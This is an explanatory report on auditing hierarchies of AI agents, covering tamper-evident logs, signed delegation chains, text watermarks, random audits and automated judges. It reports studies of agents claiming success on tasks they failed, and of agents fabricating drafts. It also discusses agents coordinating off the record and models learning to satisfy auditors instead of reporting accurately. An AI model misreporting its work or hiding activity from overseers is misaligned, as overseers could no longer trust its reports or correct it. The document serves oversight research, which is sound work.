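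Even a log of every token would not establish that clause 14 supports the claim, because that requires reading both and judging. It also would not establish that worker 11's report influenced the manager. To test that, a developer could rerun the manager without the report and see whether its conclusion changes. Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers who want auditable agents to log each step but not each token, and to spend the rest of the budget on the ability to rerun agents and on a consistent procedure for judging support.

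A statement can also influence a conclusion without supporting it. A manager agent might lower its risk rating because of a worker's reassuring remark that has no basis in the contract. If the record links the remark to the rating, an auditor needs to know whether the link indicates influence or support.

The survey found that many systems record tool calls or sources, but few keep detailed records and use them for several purposes, such as checking claims, finding the cause of failures and blocking unsafe actions. None of the benchmarks it cataloged tests the whole path from evidence through tools, memory and messages to the final answer. The largest gap was protection against changes to the log, which none of the descriptions of the compared systems established. An unprotected log is good enough for a developer fixing their own software, but it is much less useful to an outsider who has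 to rely on a log held by the company that runs the agents. The survey gathered its material by following citations from 15 starting works, so it may have missed better-protected systems.

### Five properties of an auditable system

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that a system must have five properties for an auditor to reach a defensible verdict about an agent's action. The last column applies each property to the contracts.

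| Property | The auditor's question | How the contract example could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows that the worker requested a file, but not which one |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log leaves out failed attempts and retries |
| Policy checkability | Did the agents follow the rules? | A rule requires agents to open every annex, but the log does not list annexes |
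| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log shows what the worker did, but not who assigned the work |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Someone could delete the failed request without leaving a trace |

A check against a rule can end in "followed", "broken" or "undecidable". If no entry contains a field that the rule depends on, the result is always "undecidable", however many events the log contains. A company that wants to know whether agents opened every annex must decide to log this before the work starts, because nobody can add the field afterwards.

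For the fifth property, Nian and colleagues define four levels of protection. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, the system only allows new entries, so nobody can delete or reorder old ones. At the third, each entry includes a hash of the one before it. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from data, and any change to the data changes the hash. If someone alters entry 40, it no longer matches the hash stored in entry 41. The fourth adds digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.

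If one company controls the whole log, it can defeat the third level by changing entry 40 and recomputing every later hash. Signatures don't prevent this if the company holds all the keys. An outside party needs its own copy of a recent hash, taken before any dispute. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) includes this safeguard in its design. At regular intervals, the software seals the log with a single hash covering all the new messages, and the operator, vendor, insurer and regulator each keep a copy of that hash.

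Du and Chen also tested how tampering affects an audit, using simulated accidents in a factory run by robots. When they forged entries in an unsigned copy of the log, the auditing software blamed an innocent party in all 450 tests. In the signed log, the software rejected every forged entry and its verdict did not change. Deletions did more damage because missing entries cannot be recovered. The software flagged each deletion and reported a range for how responsible each party was, which always included the true value.

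### Signed records of each delegation

A shared log requires someone to run it. When agents belong to different companies, there may be nobody whom all of them trust to do so. Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition*, designed a record that travels with the work instead. In their setting, an agent does part of a task and passes the rest to another agent, which does the same until the task is finished. Message number i has this form:

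message i = (task, time, step number, deadline, sender, receiver, result so far from this step, remaining work, permitted agents, hash of message i − 1)

The sender signs the message, adds it to all the earlier ones and passes on the whole chain. The receiver checks the signatures and hashes, confirms that the deadline and the list of permitted agents still match the user's original request, and rejects the task if any check fails. At the end, the user gets the full chain and can give it to an auditor.

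The chain proves who sent each message and in what order, and that nobody has altered an honest agent's message since. Sometimes the auditor can only narrow the blame to two agents. If agent B rejects a message from agent A because of a bad signature, either A sent a faulty message or B is making a false accusation. If a task vanishes, the auditor examines the last link of the longest chain that any agent holds. These guarantees assume that every key belongs to the right agent, that dishonest agents do not work together, and that the auditor is trustworthy.

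Laws and colleagues found that signing and checking took milliseconds, on tasks that took GPT-6.1 Sol about 45 seconds. They recommend that every agent check the entire chain. But the design reduces privacy, because each agent can read everything that earlier agents wrote.

The paper tests only chains, but explains how to extend the method to branching work. A manager that merges five workers' reports would include the hash of each in its own report. This would prove which five reports the manager received, so it could not later deny having seen the warning about contract 212.

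The chain would not prove that the reports were true, because it contains each agent's own account of its work and nothing about the files it opened. If worker 11 had skipped the annex and signed "no problems found", every signature and hash would still pass. The researchers therefore add a language model that reads the messages and looks for bad behavior. The full auditor included the guilty agent among its suspects in 98% of test attacks, but in only 83% of those where an agent passed on a false intermediate result, the case closest to a false report. The model was also told that exactly one agent was guilty, so the test does not measure how often it would accuse an innocent agent when none was guilty.

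Du and Chen prove a more general limit. An auditor that sees only the record cannot both clear every agent that followed its rules and catch every agent whose wrong answer caused harm, because an honest agent can follow every rule and still reach a wrong conclusion. The exception is an auditor that can work out the right answers itself, which for the contracts requires someone to read clause 14.

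### Marking text so that its author can be found

Sometimes the auditor receives no record, because someone has copied only the final text into an email or another company's report. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) address this by hiding a mark in the text's wording.

A language model gives each possible next token a score and then picks one, usually favoring high scores. The marking software slightly raises some scores and lowers others. Which ones it changes depends on the preceding words and on a secret key that belongs to the agent. A reader cannot see the pattern, but an auditor with a registry of all the keys can test for it. For each agent a, the auditor calculates

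f(t, a) = average of x_j(a) over the w tokens starting at position t

where x_j(a) measures how strongly agent a's key favored the token at position j. For the true author the average is positive, and for everyone else it is close to zero. The auditor moves this window through the text, looks for places where the best-matching agent changes, and assigns each stretch between them to an agent.

With four to six agents running a small Llama model, the method matched 82% to 87% of tokens to the agent that wrote them. Language models given only the text got less than a third right. Marking had no clear effect on the model's accuracy in arithmetic and school mathematics, though each test had only 100 problems, too few to rule out a small effect.

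The method also helped identify which agent had caused a failure. Three standard procedures identified the right agent in 35% to 54% of cases when the transcript included the agents' names, but in at most 4% when it didn't. Using the marks to restore some of the names raised this to between 22% and 24%.

Every agent's developer has to register a key and install the marking software, which needs access to the model's token scores. Later rewriting weakens the mark. Translating text into Chinese and back lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, as did replacing a tenth of the passages with unmarked text. Nian and colleagues assume that agents cooperate, and did not test whether someone could deliberately remove or forge a mark.

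In a reporting hierarchy, ordinary summarizing is the larger problem. When a manager condenses worker 11's remark to "minor termination risk", the manager generates those words, so they carry the manager's mark. The top agent's "no major issues" carries only the top agent's mark. The mark identifies the agent that last wrote a passage, and worker 11's mark survives only where another agent copied its text word for word. Three or four words also give the detector very little text to work with, since it normally averages over 64 tokens.

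Even a perfect mark would establish only who wrote a sentence, not whether the agent had read the contract. Marks also can't be used to detect omissions, because a sentence that the agent left out has no mark.

### Volume, privacy and cost

All this may be more material than anyone can use, mainly because reading it takes time. Graphs like LEDGER's may reduce that time, and an auditor can also choose which reports to check. Storage is a minor problem. At roughly four characters per token, the 5 million tokens of contracts come to about 20 megabytes, the size of a few photographs. The log doesn't need a second copy of each contract if the company keeps the originals and the log stores a hash of the version the agent opened.

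Privacy is harder to protect. A full record may contain confidential documents, passwords, customers' details and anything else an agent came across. Wang and colleagues recommend collecting less, limiting access, encrypting records and deleting them after a set time. These measures conflict with auditing, because the auditor may need the material that someone removes. One compromise is to give outsiders only the hashes and the order of events. They could then detect a deletion without seeing any contracts, but only someone with permission to read the contract could judge whether clause 14 is dangerous.

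Protected logging seems to add little delay. *Auditable Agents* cites tests of Aegis, a program that checks each tool call against a set of rules before it runs and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was under 24 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. But Aegis held up 1.2% of harmless calls, and it recorded which agent acted but not the full chain of agents that had delegated the task. An auditor of a hierarchy would need that chain, so a developer would have to add something like the signed messages above.

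### When the record itself is wrong

Protecting a log from changes does not make its entries true. If an agent writes "annex reviewed" in a log it controls without reviewing the annex, a signature only preserves the false statement. A model's written reasoning may also fail to describe what determined its answer. The software that runs the tools should therefore write the entries about tool calls, and the log should mark which entries are an agent's own account.

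A record can also be accurate but incomplete. If two workers coordinate through a shared file that the logging software does not monitor, the log might show two independent findings where there was only one. Du and Chen measured this effect by moving 31% of the coordination in their simulations off the record. The auditor could no longer see about 0.16 of the responsibility, on a scale from 0 to 1, but it never blamed anyone wrongly as a result. A developer can narrow the gap by allowing agents to exchange messages and open shared files only through the logging software.

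## How to audit the middle layers, and how much audits catch

A record is useful only if someone compares the reports with it. In an audit, someone other than the report's author does this. Managers' reports need audits most, because managers describe contracts they have never opened. But rereading everything would take as much work as the original task, so an overseer has to choose which reports to check and how.

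### Remedies from human organizations

Downs, who expected distortion to build up in tall government departments, also wrote that top officials could detect it by getting the same information through more than one channel or by bypassing the middle levels. Without these methods, they cannot tell how much the official channel distorts information, though both methods look inefficient because that channel already exists. The full theory appeared later in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967).

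For a second channel, a developer can have a second worker, running on a different model, read some of the contracts too.

An overseer can bypass the managers by reading the workers' reports. In the contract example, the 25 reports total 25,000 tokens and take about 75 minutes to read, and one of them contains worker 11's remark about the annex. Reading them all gets harder as the hierarchy grows, and reports from 2,500 workers would take 125 hours. According to Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* (1999), Downs observed that the longer messages are, the fewer people an official can hear from.

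A human boss can also question a subordinate, who may remember things that never went into a report. Questioning works less well with agents, because once a worker has finished, any agent that answers for it has only the record to go on and may invent the rest. The overseer is better off reading the record directly.

Another common remedy is to correct for a known bias. If a department's projects always cost 10% more than it predicts, its director can add 10% to each prediction. An overseer could compare a manager agent's past reports with the contracts and might find that one in five risks it called "minor" was serious. The overseer could then read "minor" as a 20% chance of a serious problem, but still wouldn't know which contracts to worry about. The correction may also stop working when the developer changes the model, the instructions or the type of contract.

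Organizations can also use messages that nobody on the way up may reword, such as alarm codes and signed forms. The equivalent for agents is a fixed field that software copies straight to the overseer's screen, but this protects only the kinds of information someone thought to include.

### Checks that nobody can predict

Supervisors who can't watch everyone all the time can still make people work as if they were being watched. *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (Calvo and Wellisz, 1978) applies this idea to Williamson's claim that loss of control limits how large a firm can grow. It shows that the height of the hierarchy sets no such limit if employees cannot tell when someone is monitoring them, but may set one if they can.

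A simplified example shows why. Suppose an employee values the effort of a day's work at $10, a supervisor checks on one day in five, and anyone caught idling loses that day's pay. Idling saves $10 worth of effort but carries a 20% chance of losing the day's pay, so any daily wage above $50 makes it worthwhile to work every day. If the employee knows which days the supervisor will check, they can idle on all the others without risk, whatever the wage. If managers also supervise only when someone is watching them, the losses multiply from level to level, as Williamson assumed.

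Surprise audits are easier to arrange with agents than with people. A developer can wait until every report is in and then choose which ones to audit, so no agent can know while it works whether its report will be checked. This also avoids a weakness of simulated tests, which a model may recognize as tests.

A worker agent has no wages, so the nearest substitute for the threat of losing pay is a penalty in training. Suppose a developer audits 10% of reports and recognizes 60% of the misleading ones it audits, so a misleading report has a 6% chance of being caught. If a false claim of full coverage earns the model one extra point whenever nobody catches it, the penalty for getting caught must be more than about 16 points for honesty to score higher on average. A penalty that large would severely punish any honest report the auditor mistakenly flagged. The model might also learn to write reports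 that satisfy the auditor instead of accurate ones.

### What a random audit can find

Suppose the top agent in the contract example also supplies a table with one short entry for each of the 500 contracts, and 25 entries are misleading. An auditor picks 50 at random and compares each with the contract and the record. The chance that the sample contains no misleading entries is

(475/500) × (474/499) × … × (426/451) ≈ 0.067

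The auditor has a 93% chance of drawing at least one misleading entry. If the auditor recognizes 60% of the misleading entries they examine, the chance of catching at least one is 79%.

But if only one entry is misleading, such as the one that omits the warning about contract 212, the auditor has a 10% chance of drawing it and a 6% chance of catching it. The table shows how these chances grow with the size of the audit, assuming a person needs half an hour to read each contract.

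| Contracts audited | Reading time | Chance of catching at least one of 25 misleading entries | Chance of catching a single misleading entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 25 hours | 79% | 6% |
| 100 | 50 hours | 96% | 12% |
| 250 | 125 hours | Over 99% | 30% |
| 500 | 250 hours | Over 99% | 60% |

Random audits are good at finding errors that a manager makes repeatedly. If a manager always turns "could not open the annex" into "no issue found", one example is enough to reveal the problem. The developer can then search the other entries for the same mistake and correct the manager's instructions, which also helps with contracts the auditor didn't sample. Audits are less useful for finding a warning that was dropped only once, because there is no pattern to search for.

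Even an audit that finds nothing is only modest reassurance. If 45 of the 500 entries were misleading, an audit of 50 would miss all of them about 6% of the time.

The 60% in these calculations is invented, but a developer could measure the real figure by planting errors. If the auditor catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate is 60%, though the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, which would make the estimate too high.

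### Where to aim the other checks

An overseer who fears one rare, costly mistake should choose many of the contracts deliberately. A contract is worth picking if a lot depends on it, a worker expressed doubt about it, or no agent read all of it.

The overseer can judge the stakes without relying on the agents. If the company's sales ledger shows that 20 customers provide most of its revenue, a person could read those 20 contracts in ten hours. Contract 212, with the largest customer, would be among them.

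Software can find doubts that managers dropped by searching the workers' reports for hedges and failed steps and listing those missing from the managers' reports. It can find coverage gaps by comparing assigned files with opened ones. Contract 212 would appear on both lists. Either check would raise the chance of catching the problem from 6% to 60%, because the auditor would certainly examine the entry.

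Choosing contracts by value, doubts, and gaps would miss a small customer's contract that a worker had read in full and confidently misunderstood, so some audits should stay random. With time for 50 audits, an overseer might spend 20 on the most valuable contracts, 15 on doubts and gaps, and 15 on a random sample of the rest.

Auditing reports that express doubt can backfire if audits affect how the developer trains the agents. If the developer audits workers more often when they write "may", and any audit might lead to a penalty, training would favor workers that leave out their doubts. The developer can reduce this risk by penalizing only false statements and by auditing plenty of confident reports too.

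### How well automated auditors do

A person cannot audit thousands of reports, so developers often ask another language model to judge whether an agent succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested such judges on "false success", its term for cases where an agent reports that it completed a task but the state of the system shows that it didn't. In one example, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has processed a $686 refund, but the database contains no refund.

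Most of the evidence comes from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks. Software compares the database at the end of each task with what it should contain, so the result does not depend on what the agent wrote. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight models, and 1,730 of them failed. The agent claimed success in 616 of the failed runs (36%) and admitted failure or handed the task to a human in 753 (44%). The rest were ambiguous. About 6% of all runs were therefore false successes.

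The rate varied widely between models. False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers. Its reasoning tended to include arguments that an action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

The share of failures that were false successes also varied by type of task. It was 45% in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could also check whether the problem was fixed. This fits Downs's case for a second channel, but only the telecom tasks had this feature, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

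In a second set of tasks, AppWorld, agents used apps for email, shopping and payments, then recorded "success" or "fail" in a database. Agents recorded success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs for which they recorded a result. The agents used older models, including GPT-4o, and Advani left out two agent designs that recorded success whenever they finished.

Advani then gave five models about 200 of the customer service runs, roughly half false successes and half real ones. The models read each run under several instructions. The table compares them with simple classifiers trained on other runs. The score is the chance that the checker rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect checker would score 1.

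| Checker | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Best language-model judge, reading the whole run | 0.59 |
| Best judge, also given the full task requirements | 0.63 |
| Best judge, with the agent's closing message removed | 0.64 |
| Word-count classifier, on tasks it had not seen | 0.85 |
| Small neural network, on tasks it had not seen | 0.83 |
| Word-count classifier, moved between airline and retail | 0.70 |

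The word-count classifier weights words and pairs of words by how often they appeared in false and real successes during training, without any understanding of the task. A related version took about a thousandth of a second per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

The judges seem to have done badly because they took confident language as evidence of success. When Advani had them compare false successes with honest failures, they consistently rated the false successes as more complete, though the agent had failed in both cases. Giving them the full requirements barely helped. The classifier had learned from labeled examples which confident messages tended to be wrong.

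Two of the paper's headline comparisons overstate the classifiers' advantage. Advani reports that when each method flagged 10% of runs for human review, a classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's runs and nearly half of the judge's, so even a perfect judge could have caught only about 22% of them by flagging a tenth of the runs. The scores in the table are a fairer comparison because they don't depend on how common false successes are, and they still favor the classifier.

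In the other comparison, on AppWorld, the classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, but every run in that test had failed, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" each time and scored 0.5. The classifier instead predicted whether a failed agent had recorded success, which anyone could look up in the database. Its 0.95 therefore does not show that it can tell false successes from real ones.

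The judges Advani tested were also models from 2025 or earlier. In Yang and colleagues' more recent study, GPT-6 Astra caught most unfaithful claims, and caught more when it followed a set procedure. The two studies used different tasks and measures, but a current model with a good procedure is probably a much better auditor than Advani's judges.

A simple classifier could still help an overseer decide what to check first. It would need examples from the same kind of work. Advani found that 50 to 100 examples of each kind recovered most of the performance lost in moving between airline and retail tasks. The contract example has only 25 misleading entries, so an overseer would have to collect examples from earlier projects. Half of the runs the classifier flagged in the 10% test were false alarms. A change in style can also fool these checkers. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure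 to sound confident, both classifiers and judges changed their verdicts in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.

For important claims, checking the facts directly is safer because the result doesn't depend on how convincing the agent sounds. Software can search the database for the refund, or the record for a successful attempt to open the annex.

### Keeping the checker apart from the writer

Most of the judges did slightly better when they could not see the agent's closing message. An auditor may therefore do better without seeing the agent's own account of its success.

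Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, builds a system around this idea. A Composer agent drafts a document, which must satisfy both a Corroborator and a Critic. The Corroborator checks the draft against all the source material. The Critic judges whether the draft is complete and well argued, but cannot open the sources, so it has to judge the text as a reader would.

Human organizations use similar separations, such as anonymous peer review, but rely on people to follow the rules. In this system, the Critic has no tool for opening the sources, so it cannot read them even if another agent asks it to.

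Waites reports that the system completed 69% of 474 small writing tasks. The Corroborator classified 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. Successful projects took an average of 4.3 rounds of drafting and checking and cost $0.29 each, and their quality scores rose by 79% from the first submission to the accepted version. One agent had the impossible task of writing a literature review from raw search transcripts. Its first attempt contained fabricated material, but after five rounds of feedback it declined the task and suggested alternatives.

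These figures show that such a system is affordable and often sends drafts back, but Waites did not run a controlled comparison with a checker that could see everything, so we can't conclude that separating the roles caused the improvement. Some of the rise in quality is also expected, because only drafts that passed the checks count as accepted. All the agents ran on Claude 4.5 models, so they might share blind spots. The system also drafted the paper about itself, under Waites's direction.

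In the contract example, a Corroborator could compare "no major issues" with clause 14 and reject the claim. A Critic that saw only the final report and the overseer's request might ask whether anyone had read the annexes. Either could miss a clause that no report mentioned. To catch such omissions, a third checker could read a contract before seeing any reports, list what the overseer should know, and then look for each item in the final report.

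### When auditors read summaries too

The records of 25 workers contain at least 5 million tokens, so an auditor will probably want a summary. The auditor could use hierarchical summarization (summaries of summaries), as Anthropic did when it reviewed the training of Claude Opus 5. But this creates a second reporting hierarchy, which can lose information in the same way as the first. Downs proposed a law that any attempt to control one complex organization tends to create another.

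A second hierarchy can still help. If each hierarchy has a 30% chance of passing on the warning about contract 212, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes it on is 51%. If both use the same model and the same criteria for what is important, they may drop the same things, and the chance could stay close to 30%. Giving the auditing agents a different question, such as which failed steps are missing from the managers' reports, should help.

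A more reliable safeguard is to let the reader go from any summary back to the raw record. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this for developers investigating why a team of agents failed. The tool's top layer shows the team's plans, where each one got stuck, and whether each step was completed, failed or never started. Clicking on a step opens a list of what the agents did and how it turned out, and clicking on an item in that list opens the original log.

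Twelve developers investigated one failed task using the tool and another using a plain chronological log. They had 20 minutes for each. They found an average of 3.67 problems when using the tool, compared with 2.25 when using the log. The tool helped most with finding bad plans and skipped steps, which are hard to see in a long list of individual actions. The developers were also more confident in their findings when using the tool, averaging 4.5 out of 5 compared with 3.4.

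The developers also agreed with each other more when they used the tool. Three developers examined each task under each condition, and all three found 58% of the problems identified with the tool, compared with 20% of those identified with the log. The tool's summaries may have helped them find the real problems, or may have led them all to look in the same places and miss the same problems elsewhere. Sheng and colleagues had no complete list of the true problems, so they could not tell which. The developers also knew from the start that the task had failed, whereas an overseer often has to work out whether anything is wrong.

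The tool's summaries rely partly on the agents' own assessments of their progress, which can be wrong. One developer saw that the agents had marked a step as progress when they had only found the same web address as under the previous plan. She opened the details and concluded that the agents had not taken their earlier work into account. If she had seen only the top layer, she would have had to trust their assessment or guess.

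A link to the record doesn't help if the summary omits an item, because there is nothing to click. Software, rather than a model, should therefore create the list of items. In the contract example, the software would make one row for each of the 500 contracts and show which files the agents opened, and a model would add only the description. Contract 212 would then still have a row, marked "annex not opened", even if the model wrote no description for it.

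The overseer also needs to open some records that look fine. Suppose they read 20 contracts and the matching records in full and find five problems, three of which appear in the summaries. The summaries then include 60% of the problems found in the sample, although five problems are too few for a precise estimate of the overall rate. Having someone read a small part of the original material and use it to judge the summaries of the rest can also end the chain of auditors checking auditors.
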